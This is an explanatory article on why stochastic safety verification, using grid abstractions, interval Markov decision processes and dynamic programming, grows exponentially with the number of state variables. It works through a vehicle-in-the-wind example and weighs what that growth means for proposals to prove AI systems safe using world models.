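# The curse of dimensionality in stochastic verification and the scale of AI world models

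## Safety probabilities, finite models and world models

Stochastic verification, a field between control theory and computer science, computes with a mathematical guarantee how likely a system is to meet its requirements when chance affects its behaviour. Typical examples are a drone in gusty air, a docking spacecraft and the heating of a building. Complete safety often cannot be guaranteed for such systems, since a strong enough gust, for example, will crash the drone. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) therefore treats safety as something that may hold only with some probability, and aims to compute that probability.

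The usual method cuts the range of each variable into small pieces and goes through every combination of pieces. Each extra variable multiplies the number of combinations, and beyond a handful of variables the calculation is too large for any computer. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality. It has become a concern in AI safety because some researchers propose to prove AI systems safe with the same kind of calculation, using a model of the world instead of the model of the drone.

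### A vehicle in the wind

Picture a vehicle on a straight track that has to come to rest in a loading bay. Two numbers describe it at any moment, its position p in metres and its speed v in metres per second. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called such quantities state variables: together they fix the condition of the system at a given time. Once a second a controller changes the speed by some amount u, and the wind adds a random push w:

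next position = p + v
next speed = v + u + w

Suppose that w is drawn independently each second from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m/s. This gives a discrete-time stochastic system, which consists of a state, an input, a random disturbance and a rule that turns these into the next state at fixed intervals. Most of the definitions below follow Badings's doctoral thesis at Radboud University, *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2025), which contains the formal definition.

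The *state dimension*, written n, is the number of variables needed to describe the system at one moment, which here is 2. It depends partly on the modeller's choices, because the state has to contain everything in the present that helps to predict the future. If gusts last for several seconds, the current wind helps to predict the wind a second later, so the wind has to join the state and n rises to 3. Badings' example of a simple steered vehicle also has three variables, two coordinates and a heading. An aircraft that can move and turn freely in space needs twelve, not counting any for the weather.

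The *transition kernel* gives the probability distribution of the next state, given the current state and action. At 4 m/s, with a command to brake by 1 m/s, the vehicle's next speed follows a bell curve centred on 3 m/s. The vehicle fails to slow down only if the wind adds 1 m/s or more, which is two standard deviations and has a probability of about 2.3%.

A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state. "Brake by 1 m/s whenever the bay is less than 30 metres away" is a policy, and so is a neural network with two inputs and one output. A policy may also depend on the time left.

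Suppose the bay lies between 95 and 100 metres, a wall stands at 100 metres, and the vehicle has a time limit of 30 seconds. The target set contains every state with a position inside the bay and a speed below 1 m/s. The unsafe set contains every state with a position beyond the wall. The *reach-avoid probability* is the probability of reaching the target set within the time limit without first entering the unsafe set. In Badings' definition, the vehicle can arrive at any time within the limit, and what it does afterwards doesn't matter. The probability of staying out of the unsafe set for 30 seconds is one minus the probability of entering it, so plain safety needs no separate theory.

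### Computing the probability backward

A simple model of the vehicle has three states: under way, parked and crashed. In each step, a vehicle under way parks with probability 0.3, stays under way with probability 0.6 and crashes with probability 0.1. The parked and crashed states are final. This model is a finite Markov chain, meaning a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The question is how likely the vehicle is to park within three steps.

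The calculation starts at the end, where being parked has the value 1 and the other two states have the value 0. With one step left, being under way has the value 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3. With two steps left, its value is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, and with three steps left it is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.588, which is the reach-avoid probability. Each step uses only the values from the one before, so the work grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas a list of all possible histories would soon become unmanageable. This method is dynamic programming, which Bellman founded.

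The same recursion applies to the real vehicle with its continuous position and speed. Write Vₖ(x) for the probability of success from state x at second k. It equals 1 in the target set and 0 in the unsafe set, and everywhere else

Vₖ(x) = ∫ Vₖ₊₁(y) T(dy | x, πₖ(x)),

where T is the kernel and πₖ the policy at second k. In words, the value now is the average of the values one second later, weighted by how likely the kernel makes each next state. The trouble is that x now ranges over infinitely many points. Badings explains that an exact answer is out of reach in general, even for a fixed policy: one must either store a whole function over the state space for every second or evaluate a nest of integrals as deep as the time limit. The common way out is an *abstraction*, a simpler and usually finite model whose computed bounds carry over to the original system.

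### Choosing the action

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with actions. If the numbers above describe a slow approach to the bay, a second action could be a fast approach that parks with probability 0.5, stays under way with probability 0.1 and crashes with probability 0.4. The recursion now allows a choice between the two approaches at every step.

| Steps left | Always slow | Always fast | Best action at each step |
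|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 (fast) |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.6 (slow) |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.555 | 0.66 (slow) |

The best policy goes slowly while there is time and gambles on the last step. It beats both constant policies because, under a time limit, the best action in a given state can depend on how much time is left.

Checking one fixed policy and finding the best policy are different problems. If the vehicle already runs on a controller that always goes fast, its probability is 0.555, even if another policy provably reaches 0.66. Certifying a trained neural network is a checking problem. A designer who can still choose the controller may search for a policy instead. Badings searches only for a policy whose guaranteed probability meets a required threshold, and reports failure if the method doesn't find one. A good enough policy may still exist after a reported failure, because the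 method can miss it.

One can also run the recursion with the worst action at every step. In the example this gives 0.548, so any policy parks the vehicle with at least that probability. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the policy, so it can cover an AI system that nobody understands. With a real vehicle, however, the guaranteed probability falls to about zero, because some sequence of actions leads straight into the wall.

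### Intervals and the adversary

Finite models of continuous systems seldom have exact transition probabilities. In a small example from Badings, a chain moves with probability 0.35 to a state from which it reaches the goal with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.4 to another state from which it reaches the goal with probability 0.6. The true chance of success is 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.485. Merging the two middle states makes the model smaller, but the merged state has no single probability of reaching the goal, only a range from 0.6 to 0.7. Intervals arise in the same way when one grid box represents all the points inside it.

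An *interval Markov decision process* (IMDP) is a finite decision model that has such an interval for each transition probability. To get a guarantee from it, the analyst imagines an adversary, which Badings and others in the field call nature. At each step, after the policy picks an action, the adversary picks the probabilities within the intervals that are worst for success. In the merged chain it picks 0.6, so the computed chance of success is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

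The adversary's choices are limited because its probabilities must add up to one. Suppose that in the slow approach the chance of parking lies between 0.2 and 0.4, of staying under way between 0.5 and 0.7, and of crashing between 0.05 and 0.2. The three lower bounds add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the adversary to distribute. It first raises the chance of crashing to its maximum of 0.2, then adds the remaining 0.1 to staying under way, which becomes 0.6. Parking stays at 0.2. Three steps of the backward recursion with these numbers give 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392. This is *robust value iteration*, the backward computation of a safety probability with the worst allowed transition probabilities at every step. Using the most favorable allowed probabilities instead gives 0.741. The 0.588 from the exact chain lies between the two because the exact probabilities were among those allowed.

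A bound is *sound* if it is guaranteed to hold for the original model, and *tight* if it is also close to the true value. Badings' bound of 0.45, against a true value of 0.485, is sound and fairly tight. The 0.392 bound is also sound but much looser, entirely because of the width of the intervals. A bound of "at least 0.004" could be sound too, but it would be *vacuous*, meaning too loose to act on. Most of the practical difficulty is in getting bounds tight enough to be useful. In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025) report that existing tools returned trivial results on systems with six and seven variables, while their own method proved a success probability above 0.95.

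A certificate needs only a one-sided bound. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) defines the problem, for a system with no inputs left to choose, as deciding whether the reach-avoid probability is at least a required value from every allowed starting state. A lower bound on the value function that meets this threshold is sufficient, even if the true probability is much higher. If the lower bound falls short, the result is inconclusive, because either the system is unsafe or the bound is loose.

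Every such bound holds for the model, and applies to the physical vehicle only to the extent that the model's equations and assumed wind are accurate.

### Bellman's phrase

Richard Bellman ran into the growth in the 1950s, when he tried to run his recursion on the computers of the day. The phrase itself comes from a preface. Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, a set of university lecture notes, traces it to a technical report of 1956, where Bellman warned that problems with many variables are "quite definitely not routine" to solve and gathered the difficulties under the heading that stuck. (Badings dates the term to the sixties, which is some years too late.)

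*Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, a short article by Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), shows most plainly what Bellman meant by the curse of dimensionality. It considers storing a value function as a table, which has M^N entries if each of N variables can take M values. The article calls the algorithm extremely efficient for one variable and feasible for two. Three variables with a hundred values each require a million entries, which was more than the machines of the time could handle. A laptop now holds a million numbers easily, but a grid of the same fineness in six variables has a trillion points and takes up eight terabytes at eight bytes per number. Sixty years of better hardware have made only a few more variables feasible.

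To avoid storing the table, they approximated the value function by a polynomial and kept only its coefficients, trading extra computing time for "additional memory capacity, which does not exist". For five variables, they compared the 252 coefficients of a degree-five polynomial with ten billion grid values. The saving depends on the value function being smooth enough for a low-degree polynomial to fit. In their numerical test, which had a single variable, the polynomial agreed well with a grid solution. That is some evidence of accuracy but not a sound bound, and the difference matters a great deal for a safety claim.

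The phrase has since acquired a stronger meaning. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension*, a problem suffers from the curse when the computation required by even the best possible algorithm grows exponentially with the dimension. Mathematicians establish this with proofs that cover all algorithms. The article's list of cursed problems includes numerical integration but not convex optimization. Bellman's complaint concerned only one method, the table. The exponential growth in safety verification could come from the table or from the problem itself, and hopes of verifying systems much larger than a drone depend on which it is.

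### The question for world models

A *world model* predicts how an environment responds to actions. People can write one by hand, as with the two equations for the vehicle, or a neural network can learn one from data. A learned model usually keeps a *latent state*, an internal vector that summarises what it has observed, and the length of this vector corresponds to n. The world model supplies the transition kernel, and the AI system is the policy. A proof of safety would be a sound lower bound on the probability that this policy, acting in this model, stays out of a set of unacceptable states.

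One can imagine what such a model would contain for a warehouse robot. A general AI system might write software, advise a ministry and run laboratory equipment in the same week, so the model would have to include whatever its actions could affect that bears on the harm in question. Nobody has a good count of the variables, but there would be very many. Existing methods with real guarantees handle only a handful, and Mathiesen and colleagues describe the techniques for ordinary engineered systems as commonly limited to low dimensions. Better methods might close this gap by exploiting structure in the model, splitting it into parts, compressing it or doing without the grid, or some of the gap might remain whatever the method.

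## How a grid abstraction is built and why it grows exponentially

An interval model of a continuous system has one state for each grid box. Its intervals are narrow enough to be useful only if the boxes are small, which means there must be many of them.

### From cells to intervals

Mathiesen's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (2026), sets out the usual construction as an algorithm of a dozen lines. The algorithm cuts a bounded region of the state space into boxes, called *cells*, and each cell becomes one state of the finite model. If the controller can apply any input within a range, the analyst picks a finite number of inputs as actions. The laborious step is finding, for every starting cell, action and destination cell, the lowest and highest probability of landing in the destination, over all points of the starting cell.

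Suppose the vehicle in the loading-bay example has to keep its speed between 0 and 5 m/s, and we consider only that speed, cutting its range into five cells 1 m/s wide. From a speed between 3 and 4 m/s, a command to brake by 1 m/s gives an expected next speed between 2 and 3 m/s, and the wind adds a random push with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If the expected speed is 2.5 m/s, the vehicle lands in the cell from 2 to 3 m/s with probability 0.683. If the expected speed is 2 or 3 m/s, at the edge of that cell, the probability falls to 0.477. The finite model therefore assigns this transition the interval from 0.477 to 0.683. No single probability is right for the whole starting cell, which is the reason *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) gives for using intervals.

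These bounds take more work with several variables. When the noise is normal and the dynamics are linear, the highest probability can be found by solving a well-behaved optimization problem, and the lowest occurs at a corner of the set that the cell moves to (a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners). Mathiesen also gives a quicker method that encloses the set in an upright box, bounds each variable separately and multiplies the results. The bounds are still sound but looser, because the method may combine the worst position with the worst speed even when no point of the cell has both. For nonlinear dynamics, the algorithm has to enclose the set that the cell moves to, and if the policy is a neural network, it also has to enclose the range of the network's outputs across the cell.

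*Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) handles noise that is not normally distributed by dividing the noise into pieces as well. For each piece, the tool computes the set of states the system could reach from the starting cell. If that set lies entirely inside the destination cell, the piece's probability counts towards both the lower and upper bounds on the transition probability. If the set partly overlaps the destination cell, the piece's probability counts towards the upper bound only.

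The vehicle may also leave the region, for example if a gust pushes its speed above 5 m/s, and the finite model has to account for that probability. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022) adds one extra state to the N cells for this purpose. In a safety problem this state is a *sink*, which the system never leaves, and the analysis counts any run that enters it as a failure. This is pessimistic, because the real vehicle might slow down again, but it keeps the bound sound.

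Grid cells seldom line up with the target and unsafe sets. To compute a lower bound, Mathiesen and colleagues count a cell as part of the target only if it lies entirely inside it, and as unsafe if any part of it touches the unsafe set. Suppose the target is a bay that begins at 95 metres, and position cells are 2 metres wide, starting from zero. The cell from 94 to 96 metres is only partly inside the bay, so a vehicle parked at 95.5 metres is not counted as having reached it. They found that their error sometimes rose slightly on a finer grid, and attributed this to the same kind of misalignment.

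Robust value iteration on the finite model then gives a policy, which is the best action for each cell at each time. The real vehicle's controller finds the cell containing the current state and applies that cell's action for the current time. Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the true reach-avoid probability under this policy lies between the lower and upper values that the finite model gives for the starting cell. The proof is by induction over the time steps. At each step, the intervals allow the true transition probabilities, so the worst allowed probabilities can't give a higher value than the true ones.

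### The greedy step

In every backward step, the tool must find the worst allowed probabilities for each cell and action. This is a linear program, and a worst choice always lies at a corner of the set of allowed distributions. Listing all the corners is impractical because there can be too many. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a family of cases in which their number grows very rapidly. With 21 destinations, each allowed a probability between 1/22 and 3/22, there are nearly 3.9 million corners for a single cell and action.

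A greedy rule called O-maximization, short for order-maximization, finds the right one directly. It sorts the destinations by value, gives each its lower bound, and then hands out the remaining probability from the worst destination upwards, filling each to its upper bound before moving to the next. The same procedure gave 0.392 for the slow approach to the bay.

As a fuller example, suppose the backward recursion for the braking vehicle has already assigned the five cells the values in the second column, with the middle speeds the safest.

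| Destination | Value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside 0–5 m/s (sink) | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4–5 m/s | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 0–1 m/s | 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 3–4 m/s | 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.477 | 0.454 |
| 1–2 m/s | 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.477 | 0.023 |
| 2–3 m/s | 0.9 | 0.477 | 0.683 | 0.477 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.523, which leaves 0.477 to assign. The sink gets practically none of it, since its upper bound rounds to zero. The cells 4–5 and 0–1 get 0.023 each, and the remaining 0.431 goes to the cell 3–4, which stays just below its upper bound. The expected value is 0.677. No other allowed choice gives less, because any change would have to move probability from a worse destination to a better one. Applying the same rule from the best destination to the worst gives the upper bound on the expected value.

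The computation takes one sort and one running sum for each cell and action. Mathiesen shows that both phases can run in parallel on a graphics processor.

The value 0.677 is too low for two reasons. First, the adversary can choose the worst point in the cell, since the vehicle might be there. A vehicle at the centre, at 3.5 m/s, has an expected value of 0.788, while one at the worst point, just under 4 m/s, has 0.684. Second, the adversary can choose a distribution that no point in the cell produces. Here it raised the probabilities of both very low and very high speeds, as though the vehicle were at both ends of the cell at once, which lowered the value further to 0.677. This second loss is small here but can be large.

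A third loss accumulates over time. The adversary chooses afresh for every cell and action at every step, so a vehicle can start each second at the worst point of whichever cell it has reached, even if its actual motion would have carried it somewhere better. Linking the choices could reduce this loss, but Badings notes that once the choices for different cells and actions are no longer independent, most problems become NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general algorithm for them. Keeping the choices independent makes the result looser but allows the rest of the calculation to run quickly.

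### Counting cells and bytes

As in Bellman's table, dividing each of n axes into k cells gives kⁿ cells. A flat model stores a lower and an upper bound for every pair of cells under every action. With |S| cells and |A| actions, that is 2|S|²|A| numbers. Since |S| = kⁿ, the total is 2k²ⁿ|A|, with twice the exponent of the cell count.

Eight cells per axis is a coarse grid. The cells for the vehicle's speed would be more than 0.6 m/s wide. Suppose there is only one action, as when checking a fixed policy, and each number takes 8 bytes.

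| State dimension n | Cells | Flat storage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 66 KB |
| 4 | 4,096 | 268 MB |
| 5 | 32,768 | 17 GB |
| 6 | 262,144 | 1.1 TB |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 70.4 TB |
| 10 | about 1.1 billion | about 18 exabytes |

Each extra variable multiplies the storage by 64. A good workstation can store the abstraction for five variables but not for six. Mathiesen and colleagues get the same figures, 1.1 and 70.4 terabytes, for their six- and seven-variable test systems. The aircraft with twelve state variables would need about 76 zettabytes, and ten possible actions would multiply any of these figures by ten. Halving the cell width multiplies the storage by 4ⁿ for n variables, or 4,096 for six.

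Tools can avoid storing the many pairs of cells between which the system practically never moves. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) reports the memory this takes for a model of room temperatures with one variable per room and 12 cells per axis. With four rooms the grid has 20,737 states, counting the one for leaving the safe region. The interval model took 0.2 GB, while storing every pair would take about 6.9 GB. Memory still grows exponentially with the number of rooms. Going from two rooms to three multiplied it by more than sixty, and going from three to four multiplied it by fifty. If the noise can carry the system to three cells along each axis, the system can reach 3ⁿ cells from each cell, so a grid with n variables and k cells per axis has (3k)ⁿ useful transitions. For k = 8 and ten variables, storing them still takes about a petabyte.

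### Exact probabilities with a separate error bound

Before interval models became common, researchers mostly built an ordinary Markov chain or Markov decision process and bounded the error separately. Mathiesen and colleagues cite a 2010 article by Abate, Katoen, Lygeros and Prandini as an example. The method picks one representative point in each cell, computes the exact probabilities from that point, and uses them for the whole cell. The result alone guarantees nothing, and Badings calls the error from plain discretization unacceptable in safety-critical settings. To get a guarantee, the analyst proves a bound on the error and subtracts it from the result.

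The proof rests on how quickly the density of the next state can change when the current state moves a little. A bound on that rate of change is a *Lipschitz constant*, written H here. If two points in a cell are at most δ apart, the densities of their next states differ by at most Hδ at every point. Added up over a region of volume L, the difference in any probability is at most HδL. The error recurs at each of T steps, which gives

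error ≤ T × δ × H × L.

*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, gives a bound of this form. The software tool *FAUST²* (2014) uses such a bound to choose the grid. The user enters a time horizon and the largest acceptable error, and the tool generates a grid fine enough to keep the error within that limit. The tool needs a bounded state space, because the volume L would otherwise be infinite.

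For normal noise with standard deviation σ, *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) gives H = 1/(σ²√(2πe)), which is about 0.97 for the vehicle's speed. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 over 10 steps, on a range of 5 m/s, then requires cells about 0.0002 m/s wide, or about 24,000 cells for one variable. For two such speeds, along and across the track, each with its own independent wind, the same formula requires about 137,000 cells per axis, or 19 billion in total. The count per axis also rises because both the volume L and a cell's diagonal grow with the number of variables.

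An interval model needs fewer cells. In the braking example, the adversary could assign 0.477 of the probability freely. Shrinking the cells to 0.1 m/s reduces this free share to 0.079, and in general it is roughly 0.4 times the cell width divided by σ. The gap between the upper and lower bounds can grow by at most the free share at each step, so keeping the total gap below 0.01 over 10 steps takes about 4,000 cells for one speed. For several independent speeds, the free shares roughly add. Two speeds therefore need about 8,000 cells per axis, or 64 million in all, and six need about 24,000 per axis, or about 2 × 10²⁶ in all.

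These worst-case figures assume that the adversary can use all of its free probability at every step to turn certain success into certain failure. Real problems are usually easier. For example, Mathiesen and colleagues guaranteed a success probability above 0.95 with six variables, using a grid with 8 cells per axis.

They also compared the two approaches on a parking problem with two variables and a horizon of 100 steps. The tool SySCoRe, which builds ordinary Markov decision processes, had a mean error of 0.029 with 90,000 cells. Their interval model, which uses factored storage, had a mean error of 0.020 with 2,500 cells. The two used similar amounts of memory, 29 MB and 36 MB respectively, because an interval model stores far more per cell. They expect the smaller number of cells to matter more as the dimension rises. This is plausible but untested against SySCoRe, which can only grid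 systems with two variables.

Gracia and Lahijanian attribute the conservatism of ordinary models to calculating the error separately. The formula gives the same error for every starting state, however far from danger, and that error grows with the horizon. An interval model includes uncertainty in the recursion, where uncertainty about which of two equal-value cells the system will reach adds no error.

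### Why small noise needs smaller cells

Lighter wind makes the vehicle safer but requires a finer grid, because there is less randomness to blur the difference between two starting points in the same cell. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, a vehicle that starts 0.1 m/s faster than another has nearly the same distribution of next speeds. At 0.05 m/s, the means of the two distributions are two standard deviations apart, and the adversary's free share is again 0.477.

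Halving the noise therefore requires halving the cell width to keep the free share the same. That takes 2ⁿ times as many cells and 4ⁿ times the flat storage, or 64 and 4,096 times for six variables. The separate error bound is even more sensitive to noise. H for one variable grows with the inverse square of σ, so halving the noise requires cells a quarter as wide to keep the same bound.

The vehicle's position is the limiting case. Wind changes the speed, which affects the position only a second later, so the present state determines the next position exactly. From positions between 50 and 51 metres and speeds between 3 and 4 m/s, the vehicle ends up between 53 and 55 metres. Whether it lands in the cell 53–54 or the cell 54–55 depends entirely on the starting point, so the probability of each transition gets the useless interval from 0 to 1. The separate bound fails because the next state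 has no density and H is infinite. The interval model stays sound, and refining the grid still helps because it shortens the distance that the adversary can move the vehicle in one step. However, systems in which noise directly affects only some of the variables are common, and narrow intervals are hard to obtain for them.

### Uneven grids

A uniform grid wastes cells wherever the value function is flat. An adaptive scheme starts with a coarse grid, estimates how much each cell adds to the error and splits the cells that add the most. According to the survey, Soudjani and Abate's adaptive and sequential gridding can mitigate the shortcomings of the uniform bound. Cells can also be coarser along the axes that matter less. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) proves an error bound that allows this because it depends on the partition along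 each dimension, though the bound's main purpose is to let the work run in parallel. Mathiesen and colleagues use a uniform grid but acknowledge that uneven ones can be better.

How much adaptation saves depends on where the fine cells have to go. In many safety problems, the value function is flat in the interior and drops near the edge of the safe set, so the edge needs the refinement. In a grid with 8 cells per axis, 44% of the cells lie along the edge in two dimensions, 82% in six, and 94% in ten. Refining only near the edge therefore saves about half of the work for two variables and very little for ten. Adaptation saves more when the difficult states lie along a curve or a low-dimensional surface, but that saving comes from the structure of the particular problem.

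### Clusters and set-valued transitions

Better transition models exclude distributions that the intervals allow but the real system can't produce. Gracia and Lahijanian illustrate this with a system whose noise they cut into five equally likely pieces. From one cell, the first piece always leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, to region 5 or 6. No piece is certain to lead to any one region, so all six lower bounds are zero. The upper bounds are 0.2 for regions 1 and 6, and 0.4 for the others.

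An interval model allows a probability of 0.2 in region 1 and 0.4 in each of regions 2 and 3. This leaves no probability for regions 5 and 6, although the fifth piece of noise must land in one of them. If the values of the six regions rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the adversary can lower the expected value to 0.24.

One remedy is to put bounds on groups of regions too. Gracia and Lahijanian call the result a *multi-interval MDP*. In the example, the model would also require regions 5 and 6 together to receive at least 0.2. An earlier version allowed only groups that don't overlap, such as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, so it left out the lower bound of 0.2 on regions 4 and 5 together. Overlapping groups can include that bound. With a bound for each neighbouring pair, the worst expected value in the example rises to 0.36. However, the greedy rule no longer applies, so the tool has to solve a general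 linear program for every cell and action at every step.

Their other remedy, the *set-valued MDP*, replaces the intervals with a fixed probability for each group, here 0.2 for each of the five pairs, and lets the adversary choose within the group. The adversary picks the worse region of each pair, so the calculation needs only a search for the minimum, without sorting or a linear program. The expected value in the example is 0.40. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same partitions of the states and the noise, a set-valued model is never looser than a multi-interval model, whatever groups the multi-interval model uses.

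Their experiments support this. With four rooms, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.150 for the interval model and 0.021 for the set-valued one, on the same 20,737 states. In a steering problem with three variables and 27,001 states, the average guaranteed success probability rose from 0.479 with the interval model to 0.707 with the set-valued one, while the success rate in simulation was about 0.9 under either controller. The set-valued model therefore closed only about half of the gap between the guaranteed and simulated success rates.

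The better bounds need more memory as the dimension rises. The set-valued model was the smaller of the two for two rooms, but it grew more than a hundredfold with each added room, and for four rooms it took 0.54 GB against the other model's 0.2 GB. Part of this growth comes from the noise, which is also divided into a grid. Gracia and Lahijanian used 17 pieces of noise for two rooms, 65 for three and 257 for four, about four times as many each time, because each room has its own source of noise.

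### What remains exponential

Each of these improvements reduces one factor in the memory or computation required. Sparse storage cuts the number of destinations stored per cell, and factored storage, which keeps one small table per state variable, cuts the numbers needed to describe those destinations. Interval and set-valued models reach a given accuracy with fewer cells per axis, and adaptive grids concentrate cells where they improve accuracy most. A smaller k shrinks the base of the exponential, which may make a previously infeasible six-variable problem feasible. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because robust value iteration needs a value for every cell.

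Even if storing the transitions took no memory, Bellman's table of values would still have to be stored. With 8 cells per axis and 8 bytes per value, the table takes 8.6 GB for ten variables and about 9 exabytes for twenty. A grid needs at least two cells per axis to distinguish between values of a variable, and with 100 variables that makes about 10³⁰ cells. Sharper bounds on the transitions cannot reduce that number. Only an algorithm that avoids visiting the cells one by one could handle a grid of that size.

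## Lower bounds on the cost of any algorithm

Only a proof about all algorithms can settle whether a better algorithm could avoid the grid's exponential scaling, and any such proof depends on what information about the system the algorithm is given.

### A hidden change in the kernel

In *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) answer the question for one class of problems. The state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the action is a list of m such numbers. The kernel has a density P(y | x, u), which gives the relative likelihood of moving to state y after taking action u in state x. Each step has a cost g(x, u), discounted by a factor α < 1 for every step of delay. The task is to compute the lowest expected total cost from every state to within ε. Chow and Tsitsiklis assume that P and g both have a Lipschitz constant of at most K, and that the absolute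 value of g is at most K.

The algorithm doesn't get formulas for P and g. It can look up their values at any points, choosing each point in the light of what it has found so far, and it can do exact arithmetic. Any algorithm that succeeds on the whole class then needs, on some member of the class, at least

c / ((1 − α)² ε)²ⁿ⁺ᵐ

lookups, where c depends on n and m but not on α or ε. The exponent counts the coordinates of the present state, the next state and the action. When there is only one action, as in checking a fixed policy, m drops out and the exponent is 2n. The flat table of transition probabilities has the same exponent, with its k²ⁿ entries.

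Halving the allowed error multiplies the bound by 2²ⁿ⁺ᵐ. This factor is 32 for the vehicle, which has two state variables and one input, and about 268 million for an aircraft with twelve state variables and four inputs.

Like interval models, the proof uses an adversary, but this one changes the system after seeing where the algorithm looked. The adversary starts from a simple system in which the next state is uniformly distributed whatever the state and action, and the cost is the first coordinate of the state. The proof divides the space of all triples (next state, state, action) into boxes of side δ. If the algorithm makes at most a quarter as many lookups as there are boxes, at least three quarters of the boxes stay untouched. Then, for at least half of the state boxes, there is some action under which at least half of the next-state boxes are untouched. In those, the adversary adds a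 small pyramid to the density where the next state has low cost and subtracts an equal pyramid where it has high cost. The total probability is still 1, and the pyramids are shallow enough to satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

A controller who knew about the pyramids could steer towards lower-cost states. The algorithm finds the same values in both systems, so it gives the same answer for both. The saving per step is proportional to δ because the pyramids fill a fixed fraction of the boxes (a single pyramid would hold a negligible share of the probability when n is large). Over an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − α) steps, the total saving is a constant times δ/(1 − α). If this is more than 2ε, the answer must be off by more than ε for at least one of the two systems. The algorithm therefore has to work with boxes no wider than a constant times (1 − α)ε, and the number of boxes gives the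 bound. Since the total costs differ at every starting state, the bound also applies to an algorithm that needs the value at only one state.

This version gives the bound with (1 − α) in place of its square, and it holds even for systems whose starting state soon stops mattering. The stronger bound comes from a system with two regions, one with cost 1 and the other with cost 0, and no way to move between them. The adversary adds a probability proportional to δ of crossing between them at each step. If the second region is unsafe, this is a small chance of failure among transitions that the algorithm never looked up. It raises the probability of failure over T steps from zero to roughly T times the per-step probability. The argument therefore applies to safety probabilities with little change, although Chow and Tsitsiklis state their theorem only for discounted costs.

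They also show that known discretization methods need no more lookups than this, up to a constant factor. Within this class, the grid is therefore about as good as any deterministic algorithm can be, and the growth in lookups is a property of the problem.

The constant c shrinks as n grows, which matters when applying the theorem to real problems. For six variables and K = 1, the constants in the first proof make the bound vacuous until (1 − α)ε falls below about 4 × 10⁻⁹. With an effective horizon of 30 steps, that means an allowed error of about one ten-millionth, whereas a safety engineer might accept 0.01. The proof does not try to optimize the constants, so the true threshold is probably much larger. The theorem establishes how fast the required computation grows as the error shrinks with n fixed, but not how much computation a six-variable problem needs at an error of 0.01.

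The lower bound also concerns computing the value, which is the verifier's task, not finding a good policy. The 1989 article claimed that the bounds extend to policies, but Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) explained in an erratum that their short argument doesn't establish this, though they still thought the claim was most likely true.

### Sampling the states at random

The adversary has to know which points the algorithm will evaluate. Choosing the points at random removes that advantage, and for some problems this greatly reduces the number of evaluations needed. For example, a deterministic method for averaging a function over an n-dimensional cube needs a number of evaluations that is exponential in n, while the mean of evaluations at random points has a typical error that falls as one over the square root of their number, whatever n is.

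The economist John Rust applied this idea to dynamic programming. Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, draws N states at random from the cube, once, and computes values only at those. The expected next value from state s under action a becomes a weighted average over the sample:

Σₖ V(sₖ) p(sₖ | s, a) / Σₖ p(sₖ | s, a).

The formula works for any s, so the method never has to fit a function between the sampled points, and such fitting would make the work exponential again. Each backward step takes about |A|N² operations. Rust proves that an expected error of ε requires N to grow only as n²/ε², so the total work grows as n⁴/ε⁴. The deterministic bound for the same problems grows as 1/ε²ⁿ. With ten variables and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the two expressions equal 10⁸ and 10²⁰.

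The result requires a finite set of actions. With a continuous range of actions, choosing the best one can be as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary function, and Rust cites a proof by Yudin and Nemirovsky that randomness doesn't help in that case. The result also bounds only the expected error over the random draws, which is weaker than a sound bound because an unlucky sample can have a larger error. The decisive condition is that the density p has an upper bound that doesn't grow exponentially with n.

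Suppose n vehicles drive side by side, each with a speed between 0 and 5 m/s and its own wind with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. For one vehicle, the density of the next speed peaks at about 4 times the uniform density. For ten vehicles, the joint density peaks at 4¹⁰, or about a million, times the uniform density, and almost all randomly drawn states fall where it is close to zero. A standard variance calculation shows that N random states give only about as much accuracy as N/2.8ⁿ draws from the true kernel. Matching 100 true draws, which estimate a probability to within about 0.05, therefore takes about 100 × 2.8ⁿ random states.

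| Vehicles | Random states needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 280 |
| 6 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 3.2 million |
| 20 | 10¹¹ |

For ten vehicles, one backward step with a single action takes about 10¹³ operations with sampling and about 10¹⁸ on a flat grid with 8 cells per axis. The number of operations for sampling still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, but with a smaller base.

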